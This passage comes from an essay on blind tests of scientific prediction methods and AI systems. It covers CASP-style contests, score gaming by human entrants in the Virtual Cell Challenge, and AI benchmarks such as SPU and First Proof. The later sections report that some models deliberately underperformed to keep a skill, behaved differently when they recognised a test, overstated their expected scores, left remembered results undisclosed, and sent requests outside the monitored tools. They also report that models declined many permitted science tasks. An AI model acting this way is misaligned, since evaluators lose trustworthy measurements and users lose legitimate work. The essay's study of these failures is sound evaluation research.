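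CACHE has a partial remedy. After the groups had selected their compounds, the organisers merged all 1,739 into one list and asked each group to predict which would bind. This tested every method on the same compounds, including many it had not nominated, so the results could show the hits it missed as well as its wrong picks. One group, whose method relied purely on physics, did clearly better than the rest on this list, though another had found the most hits in the original task. The merged list still contains only compounds that at least one group selected, so it cannot reveal a kind of molecule that every method misses.

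### CAGI: measurements with large errors

CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, asks groups to predict the effects of genetic variants before the data are public. In one 2016 challenge, they predicted how active the enzyme NAGLU would be after each of 163 single amino acid changes. Inherited NAGLU deficiency causes a fatal brain disease in children. The best predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the measured activities.

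A correlation between predictions and measurements is hard to interpret without knowing how reproducible the measurements are. CAGI's assessors estimate the noise ceiling, the best score a method could get given the noise in the measurements. They also resample the variants, as CASP's assessors resample targets, to see how much the score depends on which ones were included. For a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.49 to 0.69 with 163 variants, but 0.21 to 0.82 with 20. Some CAGI challenges use the genomes of only a few dozen patients, which is enough to detect a very good method but not to rank several decent ones.

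The leading NAGLU predictions also agreed more closely with one another than with the experiment. Random errors in the measurements could produce this pattern, but so could a weakness shared by the prediction methods, since most of them relied on how much a residue varies between species.

### How entrants raised their scores in the Virtual Cell Challenge

A poorly chosen score can reward the wrong thing even when the data are good. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran its first Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025. Its scientists used CRISPRi to turn down 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells, and measured how the activity of about 18,000 genes changed. Entrants could train on the results for 150 of the genes they turned down. The organisers used another 50 for a public leaderboard and the last 100 for the final test (BiopharmaTrend, 2025). More than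 1,200 teams submitted results.

The score combined three measures:

- Mean absolute error is the average error over all genes.
- The differential expression score shows whether a prediction identifies the genes whose activity really changed.
- The perturbation discrimination score shows whether the predicted response to turning down gene A is closer to the true response for A than to the true responses for other genes. A perfect set of predictions scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5.

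The organisers compared each measure with a simple baseline that always predicted the average response. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* acknowledges that almost all models did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. Doing worse than the baseline carried no penalty, so this measure stopped affecting the leaderboard. gmdbioinformatics (2025), in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, points out that it should have counterbalanced the other two measures. Because it didn't, entrants could distort their predictions to raise the other two scores without penalty, and transformed random data sometimes scored better than leading models.

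The simplest distortion was to multiply every prediction by a large number. Suppose turning down gene A raises the activity of one gene by 4 units and leaves a second gene unchanged, while turning down gene B raises only the second gene, by 1 unit. A model predicts that turning down A will raise the first gene by 1 unit and leave the second unchanged. The challenge measured distance by adding up the absolute differences, so the prediction is 3 units from the true response for A but only 1 + 1 = 2 units from the response for B, which makes it closer to the wrong one. Multiplied by 10, the prediction is 6 units from the response for A and 11 from the response for B, so it counts as a correct match even though its error has doubled.

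Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, found the same effect in real data. They used measured responses from a line of leukaemia cells as predictions for the stem cells. The discrimination score was barely above 0.5, but it rose to nearly 0.8 when they compared only the direction of the responses. Multiplying the predictions by a growing constant also raised the original score steeply until it levelled off. They reject the word "hacking" because the effect follows from the geometry of the distance measure. They have a point, because the predictions contained real information about direction that the original score hid. But a biologist who took the multiplied values literally would expect changes far larger than the real ones. The team chose its multiplier to raise this score and finished third.

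Other tricks required less knowledge of biology. Entrants submitted their own simulated control cells, and the scoring software identified changed genes by comparing the predicted cells with these controls. Some teams submitted raw counts for the controls and logarithms of the counts for the other cells. Taking logarithms shrinks large numbers much more than small ones, so the most active genes appeared to change most. These genes were also the ones that most often changed in the real data, so these teams' scores rose.

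The organisers updated the software to reject such mixtures. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, by claudiachu99, describes a way around the new check by setting the control cells close to zero and submitting the same average cell as the prediction for every gene. This method predicts nothing about any particular gene, yet it scored 10.2 on the training data. The team thought of it too late to try it on the leaderboard, where their best score, on different data, was 5.8. They had also noticed that the organisers' files listed how many cells had been measured for each gene, which revealed roughly how strong the effect was. Among their early attempts, copying the response of the training gene with the most similar name did slightly better than using what biologists know about the genes' functions.

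As lcmchris explains in *virtual cell challenge*, the organisers' code also had an error that made the discrimination score ignore whether a gene's activity went up or down. Correcting it during the contest cut one of claudiachu99's scores from 9.4 to 5.8.

### What the organisers changed

The organisers thought it would be unfair to change the scoring rules halfway through. Instead, they added a second $100,000 prize for the entry with the best average rank on seven measures. Only the 50 entries with the highest scores on the original three measures were eligible. Altos Labs, a biotechnology company, won it. A team can tune its predictions to two measures more easily than to seven, particularly if it learns of the extra ones late. But because the finalists were chosen on the original score, a good all-round model that ignored the loopholes might not have qualified.

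For the second challenge, Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced a harder task and a ranking based on six measures. Entrants had to predict responses in kinds of cell that they had seen only in their normal state, and the organisers supplied no training set. The leaderboard used three cell lines, and the final test used three others, which were released two weeks before the deadline. A team that had tuned its model to the leaderboard therefore had to show that the model worked on different cells.

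DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that a team from the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.440, ahead of two independent researchers at 0.335. The top five teams all started from experiments on other cells. They could do this because the rules allowed it and public data already covered most of the 300 genes, including 277 in one leukaemia cell line.

The new score still left room for improvement. Arc's analysis found that the leading models predicted responses that were too similar across cell lines. Their predictions for the same gene in different cells had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the measured responses. On the leaderboard data, turning down a gene typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. A biologist who followed up that list would waste most of the effort, so first place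 on six measures is still weak evidence that the model can replace the experiment. Lower places are even weaker evidence, because changing only how a model turned its average prediction into individual cells could shift the score by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place.

### What a good result certifies

A high score in CASP supports a claim about accuracy, because the reference covers the whole target and existed independently of the predictions. A good result in CACHE supports the narrower claim that a certain share of a group's proposals work. A laboratory with money for 100 compounds needs to know that share, but the result doesn't show whether the group found the best compounds or whether those it rejected would have failed.

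In CAFA, CAGI and the Virtual Cell Challenge, a high score means that predictions agree with an imperfect measure, and the way to fix the measure depends on what is wrong with it. CAFA's organisers can score old predictions again as biologists fill gaps in the answers. For CAGI, repeating the experiments reduces the noise. Neither approach would have fixed the first Virtual Cell Challenge, because its scoring rewarded multiplying every prediction by ten and would still have done so with data from a million more cells.

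## What have blind tests of general-purpose AI systems found?

General-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, train on much of the published scientific literature. This makes it harder to hide an answer from them than from AlphaFold 3, which learned only from structures released before a known date. In the few tests with unpublished answers, these systems predicted laboratory results somewhat better than chance and solved most of a small set of research problems in mathematics.

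### Can coding agents predict protein structures?

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run their own programs to complete a task. The agents, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had a fixed amount of time to predict the position of every atom in the CASP16 targets without using AlphaFold or any other separate neural network. In the open-book test they could search databases of known sequences and structures, and in the closed-book test they could not. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, had an average GDT_TS of 56.9 on the open-book test and 24.1 on the closed-book test.

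An average of 24.1 is about what random structures score. The open-book average is harder to interpret because it combines very different results. The agents scored nearly as high as AlphaFold 3 on targets with close templates, but less than half its score where a template search found nothing. Much of their success therefore seems to have come from finding and adapting known structures. The agents also lacked a good way to tell which of their attempts was best. When an agent had made two attempts, physics-based energy scores were hardly better than chance at picking the more accurate one.

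Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the targets were blind in 2024, when the structures were not yet public. Since then, CASP has published the results, and laboratories have released many of the structures. An agent built in 2026 may have seen a structure in training or read an assessor's description of it. With a database, it could also look the structure up unless the researchers had removed it. The template search found no match for some targets, so the database evidently did not contain those targets' structures. But nobody can remove a structure from a model that has already trained on it. AlphaFold 3 did not have this advantage, because its training data ended in 2021.

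Leakage is much more likely to raise a score than to lower it, so the closed-book result is the more informative of the two. Even if many of the structures were in Fable 5.2's training data, the model could not reproduce most of them from memory.

### Recall or general knowledge of proteins?

Jonathan Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that general-purpose models succeed by remembering proteins. He tested whether Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model, could fold a protein the way a human expert would, and monitored its reasoning for signs of memorisation. If a model names the protein and repeats facts about its known structure, that is good evidence of recall. The absence of such remarks is weaker evidence against recall, because a model can use what it remembers without writing it down.

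Ouyang also cites a benchmark in which such models beat the best automated methods of the early CASP rounds under the same conditions. If the benchmark used the original targets, their structures had been public for decades, so the result doesn't show whether the models recalled the structures or reasoned their way to them.

In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Xinming Tu (2026) tested how well models predict protein sequences instead of structures. He chose 668 proteins from 167 little-studied families of bacterial and archaeal proteins. No family had a solved structure or more than three papers about it. He gave each model the start of a protein and asked for the next amino acids, but scored only the first one. He then repeated the test with the amino acids in random order. Shuffling preserves the mix of amino acids but destroys any pattern in their order, so the difference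 between the two scores measures how much of the model's accuracy comes from those patterns.

Fable 5.2 predicted the next amino acid correctly 54% of the time in real proteins and 9% of the time in shuffled ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35% and 7.5%. The gap between real and shuffled proteins was below 3 percentage points for every model from OpenAI, Google and the developers of open-weight systems. Fable 5.2 also beat every open protein language model tested, all of which learn from sequences alone. It did better on larger protein families, as expected if it had trained on many sequences.

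This test excluded proteins with a relative at least 90% identical in UniProt, the main public database of sequences. A model could still have memorised a relative that was 80% identical and copied most of its residues. Tu later added 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training cutoff, and had no earlier relative with 50% or more identical residues. The latest Claude models could still predict these proteins, so they can't only be copying memorised sequences and must have learned patterns that carry over to new proteins.

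Ouyang and Tu could both be right, because a model can learn what protein sequences usually look like and still be unable to reproduce a particular structure it hasn't memorized. Fable 5.2 did best in Tu's test and in Dream-Folding-Bench, yet its closed-book structures were on average no better than random ones. To show that a model can predict structures without recall, researchers would need to test it on unpublished structures.

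Designing a new protein is another task whose answer can't be looked up, because no results for that protein have been published. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports laboratory evidence that the models' new designs bound to five target proteins. But a new design may still be based heavily on known binders, much as nearly all the hits in CACHE's Mac1 challenge shared a familiar core. OpenAI also announced the results itself, so the tests lacked independent organisers like CACHE's.

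### Predicting laboratory results

*Science Prediction Universe* (SPU; Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can predict which of several experiments will give the best result. In a typical task, an agent ranks 13 versions of a chemical reaction by yield. The versions differ only in one additive. The agent has up to eight hours and can search the web, install software and run simulations. The measured yields stay in a separate computing environment, where a program compares them with the agent's ranking.

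The score is Spearman's rank correlation. If the results contain no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of experiments and d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and measured rank. If the true order is A, B, C, D and an agent predicts A, C, B, D, two of the experiments are off by one place. The score is then 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0.

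SPU has 100 public tasks and 16 private ones. The public tasks come from 85 papers published between January 2025 and August 2026, so only the test's rules kept the answers from the agents. The organisers removed identifying details, monitored web searches and told agents to stop if they came across the source. The private tasks use experiments that partner laboratories had not published when the study appeared in November 2026, so neither the agents nor the models' developers had access to the answers, as in CASP.

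The study tested 12 models, one of them at two levels of effort. On the public tasks, average scores, adjusted for which tasks each model had completed, ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3.8 to 0.48 for Opus 5.5. The median score of a single run was 0.40, and agents typically put about 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. GPT-6 Astra typically ran 4.8 times as long at its maximum effort as at medium effort but scored no higher.

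On the private tasks, the 11 entries that completed at least nine tasks averaged between 0.21 and 0.41. Twelve of the 13 entries did significantly better than random. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort fell from 0.43 on the public tasks to 0.30 on the private ones, while Qwen3.8 rose from 0.23 to 0.39. GPT-6 Astra's drop could be a sign of leakage, but the tasks were also different, and there were so few that its true private average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.53. Half of the private tasks came from a single series of experiments on nanobodies. The results show that agents can predict unpublished experiments to some extent, but they don't establish which agent does it best.

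An agent's score also depended heavily on what it had to predict. All 13 entries ranked a set of battery electrolytes by conductivity almost perfectly, with scores of 0.89 to 0.95. But no entry scored above 0.07 when ranking electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages each could withstand. A chemist who trusted an agent's voltage predictions because it did well on conductivity would have been badly misled.

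Agreement between agents was weak evidence of accuracy, as it is between CASP groups that all build on AlphaFold. On the public tasks, the agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. The agents often relied on the same simple assumptions, such as that an outcome steadily rises or falls as one property increases.

Refusals made the ranking even less certain. Opus 5.5 declined 56% of the public tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 declined 69%, because Anthropic's safety filter classed those tasks as biological risks. Opus 5.5 comes first, with an average score of 0.49, if refusals are left out, but second to last, with −0.33, if each refusal gets the worst possible score of −1. Leaving refusals out better measures how well a model predicts, but a biologist who needs an answer would care about both figures.

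### Forecasting scientific advances

Researchers can also test a model on events that took place after its training data ended, which doesn't require anyone to keep the answers secret. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with a test called CUSP, described in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They collected 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 and wrote 17,429 questions about them. The answers were public by the time of the test, so they were hidden only from the models, and only if the stated training cutoff dates were correct.

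The models had to say whether an advance would happen, choose the method that would make it possible, propose a method of their own and predict the date. A program marked most of the answers against the published record, while a language model graded the proposed methods. The results for advances after each model's cutoff were:

| Model | Training data ended | Will it happen? (chance: 50%) | Which method? (chance: 25%) | Average error in date |
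|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 9.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 12.6 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 15.7 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 35.9 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 25.6 months late |
| LLaMA 3.3 | December 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 4.9 months late |

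The models were good at recognising a plausible method but no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. When they had to propose a method, even GPT-5.4 averaged only 5.0 out of 10. Its proposals were usually feasible but rarely matched what the scientists had done. All six models are older than the leading ones in SPU, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

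The yes-or-no scores are also weaker evidence about forecasting than they seem. GPT-5.4 did only about one percentage point better on advances from before its cutoff, which it could have read about, than on later ones. If a model does no better than chance even when the answer may have been in its training data, the wording of the questions could be part of the problem. The researchers created questions with the answer "no" by altering real claims. For example, one paper found that certain drugs enhance the pain relief of opioids in mice, and the altered question asked whether a method would show the same drug mechanism without this enhancement. The answer in the key is "no", but the paper can't rule out that another laboratory found such a case.

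CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so even a sensible forecaster's predicted dates would tend to be too late. Suppose an advance is equally likely to come after one, two, three or four years, and a forecaster always predicts the average, 2.5 years. If the test includes only advances from the first two years, the forecaster will be a year late on average. Uninformed guesses can also score well because the period is short. Someone who answered "February 2025" to every question would never be off by more than 13 months. LLaMA 3.3 had the best date score but was the worst at identifying methods, so its date score probably doesn't reflect a better understanding of science.

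For a sample of 500 advances, Wu and colleagues also let models search the web for information from before their cutoff. The extra information helped but did not remove the errors.

### Research mathematics without a measurement

First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. For the first batch, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems with encrypted solutions, then released the solutions a week later. Anyone could take part, and nobody formally graded the answers. OpenAI claimed to have solved six problems. Its competitor Anthropic (2026) remarked that how they had been solved mattered a lot.

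Harvard's account of the project reports that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, but that some of their proofs were almost impossible to check. It was also sometimes unclear how much mathematicians had helped. Encryption kept the human solutions secret, but it could not show whether people or AI systems had done the work, or whether a proof that differed from the human one was correct.

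The organisers therefore made the second batch more formal. According to Nature, four AI systems attempted ten problems, and anonymous specialists graded the answers. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system had solved "six or seven". The range suggests that at least one proof was hard to classify as right or wrong, even for experts.

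For the third batch, in October, the organisers ran all five systems themselves. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gives each system one attempt per problem with no further interaction, which rules out human help. The solutions stayed secret until 14 October, after the grading. About 30 specialists reviewed the systems' proofs without knowing which system had written them, and scored correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work separately.

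First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, which an academic team built around several companies' models and called ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system, though the only system built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, solved none. Some correct proofs fell short as papers. For example, reviewers thought that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately.

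ProofCouncil and the OpenAI entry each solved two more problems than in June, but the problems were new and may have been easier. CASP's assessors checked for this using ColabFold, which had hardly changed between rounds, and an older AI system could serve the same purpose in mathematics. With only ten problems, the margin of error is also wide. If they were a random sample of similar problems, nine correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%.

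The third batch also penalised incorrect answers, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank if they couldn't solve it. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a system should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The penalty therefore rewards systems that can detect their own failures, and it means reviewers have fewer bad proofs to read.

A program can compare a CASP prediction with the measured structure. First Proof's hidden solutions show that the problems can be solved, but a system may find a valid proof that is very different from the hidden one. Reviewers therefore have to follow the system's argument, so the test works only for mathematics that specialists can check. First Proof limited the third batch to problems with known proofs of at most 12 pages, but an AI system's proof may be longer.

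First Proof has a funding problem like CASP's. Anthropic and OpenAI gave it unrestricted donations, and it tested both companies' systems. Anonymous reviewing makes it hard for referees to favour a donor, and the foundation published the referee reports and the systems' logs so outsiders could check the verdicts.

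## Which of CASP's conditions hold for AI evaluation?

Anyone can copy CASP's rules, but they work partly because of the subject. Proteins have shapes that laboratories can measure, and laboratories keep measuring new ones whether or not there is a competition. Six conditions let CASP's assessors judge predictions that none of them could have made:

1. The answer comes from a measurement, so it doesn't depend on how good the evaluators are at the task.
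2. Predictors can't see the answer until their predictions are fixed.
3. New answers keep arriving.
4. The score is close to what users need.
5. The judges have no stake in who wins.
6. The participants try their best.

Each condition holds in some tests of general-purpose AI systems and fails in others.

### Answers the evaluators don't have to supply

SPU, the test of predicted laboratory results, scores agents against measurements, so the scores would be the same if the evaluators were poor chemists.

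Open-ended work is harder to score this way. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for AI agents that handle maintenance tasks for industrial equipment. The competition builds on an earlier system in which a language model grades agents on six criteria. If the agents become more capable than the grader, the grader may fail to recognise the better answer.

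Answer keys written by people can also contain errors, even when the answers are short and exact. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a corrected version of GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. Most of Claude's apparent errors on the original were evidently faults in the test.

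Tests built on published measurements are much less secure than SPU's private tasks, whose answers were unpublished. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) checked 22 language models on 12 datasets of molecular properties for signs that they were retrieving published values instead of predicting them. It flagged 47 of the 264 combinations of model and dataset, and 89 when the models used a higher reasoning setting. When the molecules were disguised, a quarter of the combinations were still flagged. The models' errors also grew, but the disguise had removed chemical information that is useful for real prediction, so the loss of recall may explain only part of the increase. Using unpublished answers is safer than disguising known ones.

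### New questions and useful scores

Laboratories run new experiments every day, so tests like SPU could continue indefinitely. Questions that people have to invent are scarcer. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once models solve most of a benchmark, only the hardest questions still separate them, that a small group of elite experts writes those questions, and that companies invest too little in them. CASP's organisers have to find proteins that are hard to predict, but they don't have to invent them.

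Choosing questions that one system fails can favour its rivals, as CASP17's rule about AlphaFold 3 may do. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, give the extreme case of a test containing only questions that model A solves and model B fails. A scores 100% and B 0%, even if they are equally good. SPU's organisers chose many of their public tasks partly by how well GPT-6 Astra did on them in trial runs, but they didn't use any model's scores to choose the private tasks.

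A ranking of reactions by yield is close to what a chemist needs, but a high rank correlation can hide a serious mistake. An agent that ranks eight reactions correctly except for swapping the best and third-best gets a rank correlation of 0.90. If those two reactions yield 90% and 60%, a chemist who runs only the agent's first choice loses 30 percentage points of yield.

The AssetOpsBench competition had a worse problem. Its scoring formula gave a 10% weight to how well an agent's answer matched the expected meaning. But this measure ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Patel and colleagues calculate that putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams.

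### Judges with a stake and participants who hold back

Behler and colleagues recommend that the people who maintain a benchmark not be the ones who develop the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, comes fairly close to this. The tests consist of abstract puzzles and, in the latest version, games. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but discloses them, and staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review its methods, but not each result.

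FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was created with less independence from the developers it tests. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them and can see the solutions to all but a holdout set. Fortune (2025) reports that this became public only after OpenAI had announced that its o3 model scored just over 25%, compared with below 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI could check the result on the holdout problems, and access to the others doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them. AlphaFold2's results at CASP in 2020 didn't raise this concern, because DeepMind didn't own the answers.

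AI companies usually want high scores, so they have good reason to enter their best systems, but those systems may decline to answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in the Agents' Last Exam test. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed over to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The evaluators therefore reported separate results for tasks Fable 5 had completed alone.

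### Are competitions the gold standard?

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that traditional testing is inadequate for generative AI. These systems accept almost any input and can produce almost any output, and there is often no single correct answer. The paper treats leakage as the most serious problem. To avoid it, a trustworthy test needs tasks that are new to the model.

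Competition organisers have long had to stop entrants from cheating, and many of their precautions, such as the isolated computers used in the Kaggle RNA contest, also prevent leakage. Sculley and colleagues want researchers to move from fixed benchmarks to a steady supply of new tasks, and to give competition results much more weight. Their paper came largely from Kaggle, Google's competition platform, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

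The evidence on leakage supports using blind competitions to evaluate AI. Cruz and Aji cite a study in which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on new problems written in the style of GSM8k. Competitions that accept a single final entry can also prevent selective reporting. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, companies tested up to 27 private versions of a model before publishing the best.

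Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper, but other work shows that a hidden test isn't enough to make a ranking reliable. In the AssetOpsBench competition, 149 teams registered and 11 met the requirements for a final rank. Patel and colleagues varied two choices in the scoring formula, and the official winner came first in only 44% of the 80 combinations they tried. The hidden test had 11 tasks for each part of the competition, so under the official formula, one more success on a hidden execution task would have added 100/11 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 1.6 points to a team's total. The winner led by 0.23 points.

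Patel and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.13 between teams' execution scores on the public leaderboard and on the hidden tasks, and concluded that public standing does not predict hidden performance. That conclusion is too strong, because with only 13 teams the true correlation could be as high as about 0.45. But the public scores were a poor guide for developers.

Cruz and Aji object to contests that announce the task in advance for a different reason, which is that entrants can engineer a system for that task alone. They propose an "LLM Olympiad" that keeps even the type of task secret. Companies would have to commit to a version of their model before seeing the tasks, and the organisers would run every entry the same way. The organisers would also publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted questions beforehand, so that outsiders could later check that nobody had changed them.

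Whether surprise tasks are better than CASP's approach depends on the claim being tested. DeepMind built AlphaFold2 for a task that CASP had announced long before, and biologists wanted a specialised program. A surprise test is more informative when a developer claims that its system is generally capable. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that a small set of surprise tasks may favour whichever abilities the committee happened to include, and that the event, which they have not yet run, would need organisers everyone trusts.

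Secret tests also give a lot of power to whoever runs them. Wohnig and colleagues propose spreading that power over a network of people who write questions and check one another's, and replacing some of the questions in every round. This would make it harder for one curator to favour a company, but more people would see the questions before the test, so leaks would be more likely.

### Who sees the questions?

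Most leading AI models run only on their developers' servers, so an evaluator has to send the questions to the company being tested. Sculley and colleagues treat anything "sent over the wire" as exposed. ARC Prize therefore keeps two hidden sets of tasks, each with 120 tasks for ARC-AGI-2 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). It sends the semi-private set to companies that agree not to retain the data, and keeps the private set for a competition in which entrants submit code. It acknowledges that the semi-private tasks may still leak over time, and releases a new version of the test roughly once a year.

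Such agreements can fail. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required data retention for that model. The Decoder later reported a score of around 20% on ARC-AGI-3 for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models, so ARC Prize evidently did test at least one of them.

Having entrants submit code keeps the test questions from being exposed, but the evaluator then needs access to the model. ARC Prize allows no internet connection during its 2026 competition, which rules out systems such as GPT and Claude that run on their developers' servers. The most secure test thus excludes many of the systems people most want to evaluate. A company could let evaluators run its model on isolated machines, but it would have to trust them not to leak it.

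The harm from exposure depends on the kind of question. If a company records an ARC puzzle, its staff can solve it and train the next model on the solution, but if it records a question about an unpublished experiment, it still has to run the experiment to learn the answer. Exposure also can't help a model that was finalized before the exposure, unless someone intervenes during the test. The main danger therefore comes from reusing questions, and using each one only once largely avoids it.

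Evaluators also have to trust that the company is running the model it named. Cruz and Aji point out that a promise not to change the version doesn't let evaluators detect hidden routing to another system. When Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8, the only record was a separate log entry. Cruz and Aji recommend reporting results from companies' servers separately from those that organisers obtained on their own machines, because the organisers' own results deserve more confidence.

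Web search is another source of leaks, because a model may find the answer online and its search terms may reveal the question to others. ARC Prize turns search off to avoid revealing its questions. In SPU, Tu and colleagues allowed searches through monitored tools. A program found that the tools had returned details identifying the source study in 110 of the 1,300 public runs. After adjusting for task difficulty, these runs scored about 0.05 higher than the same agents' other runs, though chance could explain the difference.

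### Models that recognise a test

CASP's predictors always know they are being tested, which does no harm because knowing this doesn't help them find a protein's shape. An AI model can't exceed its ability by recognising a test either, but it can hide some of that ability. In experiments, some models have deliberately answered badly after learning that a good score would lead developers to remove a skill.

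Evaluators can catch crude forms of deliberate underperformance. A model that guesses will put about half of all pairs of reactions in the right order. If it gets only 30% right over many independent tasks, it is probably using information about the correct answers to avoid them. This test would not detect a model that deliberately answers at random.

Whether a model recognizes a test matters more when evaluators want to know how it behaves. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have reported that advanced models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and that some misbehave less when they do. Good behavior in a test is then weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Keeping the answers secret doesn't solve this, because the model is reacting to being tested. Making tasks look like ordinary work may help, but SPU's instructions list forbidden sources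 and a required file format, so an agent could easily tell that it was in a test.

### Accuracy and conduct

A hidden measurement can show that a prediction was right, but not that the system acted well in making it. Suppose an AI system correctly picks the reaction with the highest yield, but the reaction needs a toxic solvent. Measuring the yield would not reveal this problem, and evaluators could also measure toxicity only if they thought of it.

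Plans are harder to judge than predictions because they change what happens. Predicting a protein's shape doesn't alter it, but once a factory follows an AI system's plan, evaluators can't observe what would have happened there under another plan. If there are many similar factories, evaluators can assign the plan to half of them at random and compare the results. But the trial can easily miss side effects that are rare, appear years later or affect people outside the factories.

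Comparing the scores that agents expect with the scores they get provides some evidence about honesty. In SPU, 63 of the agents' reports stated an expected score. These expected scores were 0.20 too high on average, and their correlation with the real scores was only 0.13. This shows that the agents judged their own work badly, but not that they lied, since they may have believed their estimates. To detect a lie, an evaluator needs evidence of what the system knew.

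Tu and colleagues therefore kept a record of every run and reported compliance with the rules separately from accuracy. In 42% of the scored public runs, the agent disclosed that it remembered relevant results, as the rules required. Nobody can tell in how many other runs the agent remembered results but didn't disclose it. In almost a quarter of the runs, the agent sent at least one request outside the monitored tools, most often to download software. None of this changed an agent's score, so a reader who looked only at the ranking would have missed it.

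### A test with unpublished reaction yields

An improved version of SPU's private test could meet most of CASP's conditions. In SPU, the organisers carried out the experiments with partner laboratories, so they had access to the answers. It would be safer if the answers didn't yet exist when the predictions were due. The test could work like this:

1. Thirty-two university laboratories each plan two sets of reactions that they want to run anyway. They send the organisers the ingredients and procedures, along with rules for when a failed experiment will be cancelled.
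2. Each AI company commits to one version of its model. The organisers run all the models with the same time limit and allow web searches through monitored tools.
3. Each system ranks the reactions in every set by yield and states how confident it is. A group of chemists does the same with the same information.
4. The organisers publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted predictions. The laboratories then run every reaction twice without seeing what anyone predicted.
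5. The laboratories send their results to three assessors who have no financial ties to the companies. The assessors cancel unreliable experiments before they see any predictions, and a program scores the rest.

The main score would be the rank correlation that SPU uses. The organisers would also report how much yield a chemist would lose by running only the system's first choice. Repeating the reactions would let them estimate the noise ceiling. If the two sets of measurements have a correlation of 0.8 and their errors are independent, a perfect prediction should have a correlation of about 0.94 with their average.

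Scores in SPU's private test had a standard deviation of about 0.4 across tasks. With 16 tasks, the margin of error on a system's average is about ±0.20, and 64 tasks would reduce it to ±0.10 if they were independent. SPU's public runs cost about $13 each in model fees, so testing 12 systems on 64 tasks would cost roughly $10,000. Recruiting the laboratories and paying for the extra measurements would probably be harder.

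If a system averaged 0.60 and the chemists averaged 0.35, this would be good evidence that the system predicts yields better than those chemists for the kinds of reactions these laboratories run, even if no assessor could follow its reasoning. The organisers could rerun the same version of the system in the next round to check whether the new reactions were easier. They would have to report refusals alongside the scores.

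The result would not show that the system could predict other properties of the same chemicals, or that its explanations were correct. A laboratory that wanted to let it order chemicals and run reactions unsupervised would need to test separately how it behaves when doing so.
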